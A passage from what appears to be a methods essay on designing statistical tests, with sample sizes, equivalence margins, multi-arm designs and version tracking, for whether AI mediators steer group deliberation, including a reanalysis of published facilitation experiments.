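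Convergence makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers randomly form groups of five from people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, so that ρ starts at zero, and every member then moves halfway towards the group's average. The standard deviation across all participants falls to 0.95, and ρ rises to 0.375. An analyst who ignores the groups will report a smaller standard error, even though the group averages vary as much as before. The reported error will be too small by a factor of about 1.6. Researchers should therefore estimate ρ from final ratings in a pilot, because an estimate from initial ratings will be too low.

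### How many groups

Suppose the researchers want to detect a steering effect of 0.3 points when ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. They test at the 5% level, two-sided, and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For independent people, the number needed in each arm is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.3² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.4 gives 549 people, or about 110 groups of five in each arm.

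Adjusting for initial ratings greatly reduces the required sample. If they correlate at 0.7 with final ratings, they account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance. With 51% remaining, the test needs only 280 people, or about 56 groups. This assumes ρ is still 0.1 after the adjustment, but it could easily be higher because a shared statement moves everyone in a group together.

| ρ | Design effect | Groups per arm | Groups per arm, using initial ratings |
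|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 78 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 110 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 173 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 235 | 120 |

Using bigger groups increases the total number of people the study needs. With ρ = 0.1, doubling the group size from five to ten reduces the number of groups from 110 to about 75 but raises the number of people from 549 to about 746.

A one-sided test, which looks only for movement towards the mediator's side, would need about 87 groups, compared with 110 for a two-sided test. Córdova and colleagues used one-sided tests for information sharing, which was legitimate because they had registered the direction. For steering, a one-sided test seems a mistake despite the smaller sample, because participants who notice a slant may move away from it, and the test would treat even a large backlash as no result.

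### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the drift test gives a non-significant result, there may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls it one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science to read such a result as "no effect".

An equivalence test can show that steering is smaller than a stated margin, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.3 points, one test checks whether the data rule out an S of −0.3 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out an S of 0.3 or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the effect counts as negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval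 lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

With 56 groups per arm and the assumptions above, S has a standard error of about 0.107. Here are three possible results.

| Estimate of S | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.56 | 0.17 to 0.53 | Steering |
| 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.38 | Inconclusive |
| 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.23 | Smaller than the margin |

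The second and third results are both non-significant, so a paper that reported only significance would describe them the same way. But the second is compatible with steering of nearly 0.4 points, and only the third supports the conclusion that the mediator did not steer participants.

With only 20 groups per arm, the standard error would rise to 0.18, and a standard significance test would miss a real steering effect of 0.3 points about 61% of the time. The equivalence test protects against this because the 90% interval would be almost exactly as wide as the margins, so the mediator could hardly ever pass. Requiring developers to pass an equivalence test therefore encourages large, careful studies, whereas accepting "not significant" as evidence of no steering rewards small, sloppy ones.

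The equivalence test needs slightly more groups than the test for steering, about 62 per arm for an 80% chance of passing if the true S is zero. If the true S is 0.1, the chance falls to about 60%, so a developer who expects a slight lean should recruit more groups.

The result of the drift test depends on the margin, the size below which a shift counts as unimportant. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients rate their back pain on a 100 mm line. They say they feel slightly better, rather than the same, at a difference of 9 mm, so researchers can treat anything less as unimportant. Deliberation has no such figure, but the margin could be the smallest shift that would change what an assembly recommends, or the usual variation among human mediators.

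A margin of 0.3 is fairly generous. Ratings on reducing the prison population rose by 0.58 points in the Habermas Machine's assembly, so a mediator could pass the test and still have caused about half of a shift that size. Researchers have to set the margin before collecting data, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to contain the interval.

A large study can still have too few participants per group to compare models reliably. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 participants, but only about 43 discussed each topic with each model. With groups this small, the lack of significant differences between most of the models' effects is poor evidence that the effects were the same.

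### The charity experiments, recalculated

Parisi and colleagues planned their sample size carefully, but only for consensus. Each of their groups went through all three conditions, so they could compare a group with itself, and the number of groups they needed was

G = (z₁ + 0.84)² / d²

where z₁ depends on the significance level and d is the smallest effect they wanted to detect, in standard deviations of the difference between two conditions. They corrected for three comparisons in Study 1 and two in Study 2.

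| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Significance level | 0.05/3 | 0.05/2 |
| z₁ | 2.39 | 2.24 |
| d | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups needed | 86 | 264 |
| People recruited | 258 (86 groups) | 796 (265 groups) |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Power for an effect of size d | 69% | 73% |

The study recruited almost exactly the number of people the formula required, which left no room for dropouts, and it lost all three members of a group whenever one quit. Power fell from the planned 80% to 69% and 73%, which weakens the study but doesn't invalidate it.

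Larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If people leave independently, the losses in Study 1 imply that about 7.6% of them quit. At that rate, about 67% of five-person groups would stay complete, so a study that needs 56 complete groups per arm would have to start with about 83 in each.

The formula doesn't apply to the more interesting result, the fall in the Global Fund for Women's share. Each group discussed each charity only once, so comparing conditions for any one charity means comparing different groups, about 75 per condition in Study 2.

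There were also nine charities and two strategies, which makes 18 tests. If facilitation had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. Bonferroni lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. The tests aren't independent, because in a fixed budget a larger share for one charity leaves less for the others, but Bonferroni doesn't require independence. The researchers report p < 0.001 for the falls of 5.5 and 3.8 percentage points, so both pass if the p-values are right.

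That depends on what data they entered into the test. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, and they don't mention adjusting for people sharing a group. If they entered one average per group, no adjustment was needed. If they entered each participant separately, the p-values are too small, possibly by a lot. The median group without a facilitator finished in complete agreement, so ρ must have been high. If ρ were 1, the design effect for a group of three would be 3, and the true standard error would be √3 (about 1.73) times the reported one.

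A p-value just under 0.001 means a gap of about 3.3 standard errors. For the summariser's 3.8-point fall, dividing by 1.73 reduces that to 1.9, which wouldn't be significant even as a single test. If the problem-spotter's 5.5-point fall had a similar standard error, its gap was at least 4.8 standard errors, or about 2.75 after the same division. That would be convincing as a single test but is just below the 3.0 that 18 tests require. These are worst cases, because the p-values could be far below 0.001.

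Parisi and colleagues also report that Gemini in Study 1 raised the International Fund for Animal Welfare's share compared with groups that had no facilitator. Study 1 had no such groups, so the baseline must come from Study 2, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

The fall for the women's fund is therefore a promising hypothesis. A follow-up study could preregister a test for that one charity in that one direction, with errors clustered by group, and would then not need to correct for the other 17 tests.

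### Reading the arms together

The strongest design has four arms, with groups assigned at random to the deployed AI, no mediator, human mediators or the same AI instructed to favour the opposite side. Researchers should state in the plan what each pattern of results will mean. In the table below, "higher" means that the deployed AI's groups finish significantly closer to the side it favours, "same" means that the difference passes the equivalence test, and "unclear" means neither.

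| AI against no mediator | AI against human | AI against opposed model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | No steering larger than the margin |
| Higher | Same | Same | Mediation itself probably moves groups this way, unless all the mediators share a push |
| Higher | Same | Higher | Lean can move groups, but the AI moves them no further than human mediators, who may share its lean |
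| Higher | Higher | Higher | The best evidence that the AI steers |
| Higher | Higher | Same | Clearer writing, or a push that the opposite instructions didn't remove |
| Same | Same | Higher | The AI matches both baselines, but a more biased one could steer this procedure |
| Any | Unclear | Higher | Lean matters, but the AI may or may not be worse than current practice |
| Any | Any | Unclear | No conclusion about steering; publish the interval and recruit more groups |
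| Lower in any column | | | The prediction failed, and any explanation is exploratory |

"Same" in the third column means little unless the two versions wrote statements with different slants, so the plan should include checking the texts for this. In a very large study, a difference can be both statistically significant and inside the margin. In that case the AI steers, but by less than the researchers had agreed would matter.

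The comparison with the opposed model should be the primary test, because it comes closest to S. If the researchers would announce steering based on any one of the three comparisons, they need to divide the 5% significance level by three, which raises the number of groups needed in each arm from 56 to about 75. The conclusion in the first row needs no correction, because it requires all three equivalence tests to succeed, and adding tests only makes that harder.

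### When the model changes

A result applies to one version of one model, and the provider may replace that version before the paper comes out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) uses this turnover to limit p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. In its protocol, researchers develop the analysis on current models, register it with a list of eligible future ones, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register the analysis.

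They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to label peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans, as human or AI. They tested 14 models, registered the whole procedure, and then tested six more models that came out afterwards. Across all 20 models and 11 ways of running the analysis, about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false finding on one model failed to reproduce it on the next. The registered test used the first of the six new models, Grok 4.20. Seven set-ups had produced a false finding on the model before it, and six of those failed to reproduce it on Grok. Their bar for a false finding was low. In the second task, 53% on 100 items was enough when the true figure was 50%, so some of the false findings may have been flukes that would have disappeared without any safeguard.

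The protocol suits a model that scores statements for slant, because researchers could otherwise tune that model until it gave the results they wanted. It doesn't suit the mediator when the question is whether a particular deployed model steers. But Thomas and colleagues also list what a plan should settle about future models, and that list can be used for a drift test. The plan should name the model families that may replace the current model and the standards they must meet, precisely enough for an outsider to apply them. It should also say what happens if a model fails those standards or the provider withdraws it.

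When the model is updated, researchers can first give the old and new versions the same stored opinions and have blinded judges score the resulting statements for slant. If the average slant on every question has changed by less than an amount fixed in the plan, a smaller live study may be enough. Otherwise, the researchers should repeat the full test, with some groups still assigned to the old version. Thomas and colleagues used tasks with no real effect, so a finding that vanished had to be an artefact. Steering, however, might vanish because the new model is fairer. If the old version still steers groups and the new one doesn't, the update probably removed the steering. If neither does, the first result may have been chance.

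Every version should be compared with the same fixed reference, not only with the version before it, because small changes can add up. With 62 groups per arm, an update that adds 0.1 points of steering has about a 60% chance of passing a 0.3-point equivalence test against the previous version. If four such updates passed in a row, the last version would be 0.4 points from the original, which is outside the margin. The reference could be human mediators working under the original instructions, or an open-weight model, whose files anyone can store and run, because no provider can change or withdraw the stored copy.

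Repeated testing also brings back the problem of multiple chances. A mediator whose true steering effect is exactly 0.3 points has up to a 5% chance of passing each time. A developer who tests ten such variants and releases the first to pass has up to a 40% chance of getting a certificate. The plan should therefore require a count of every version tested, including those never released.
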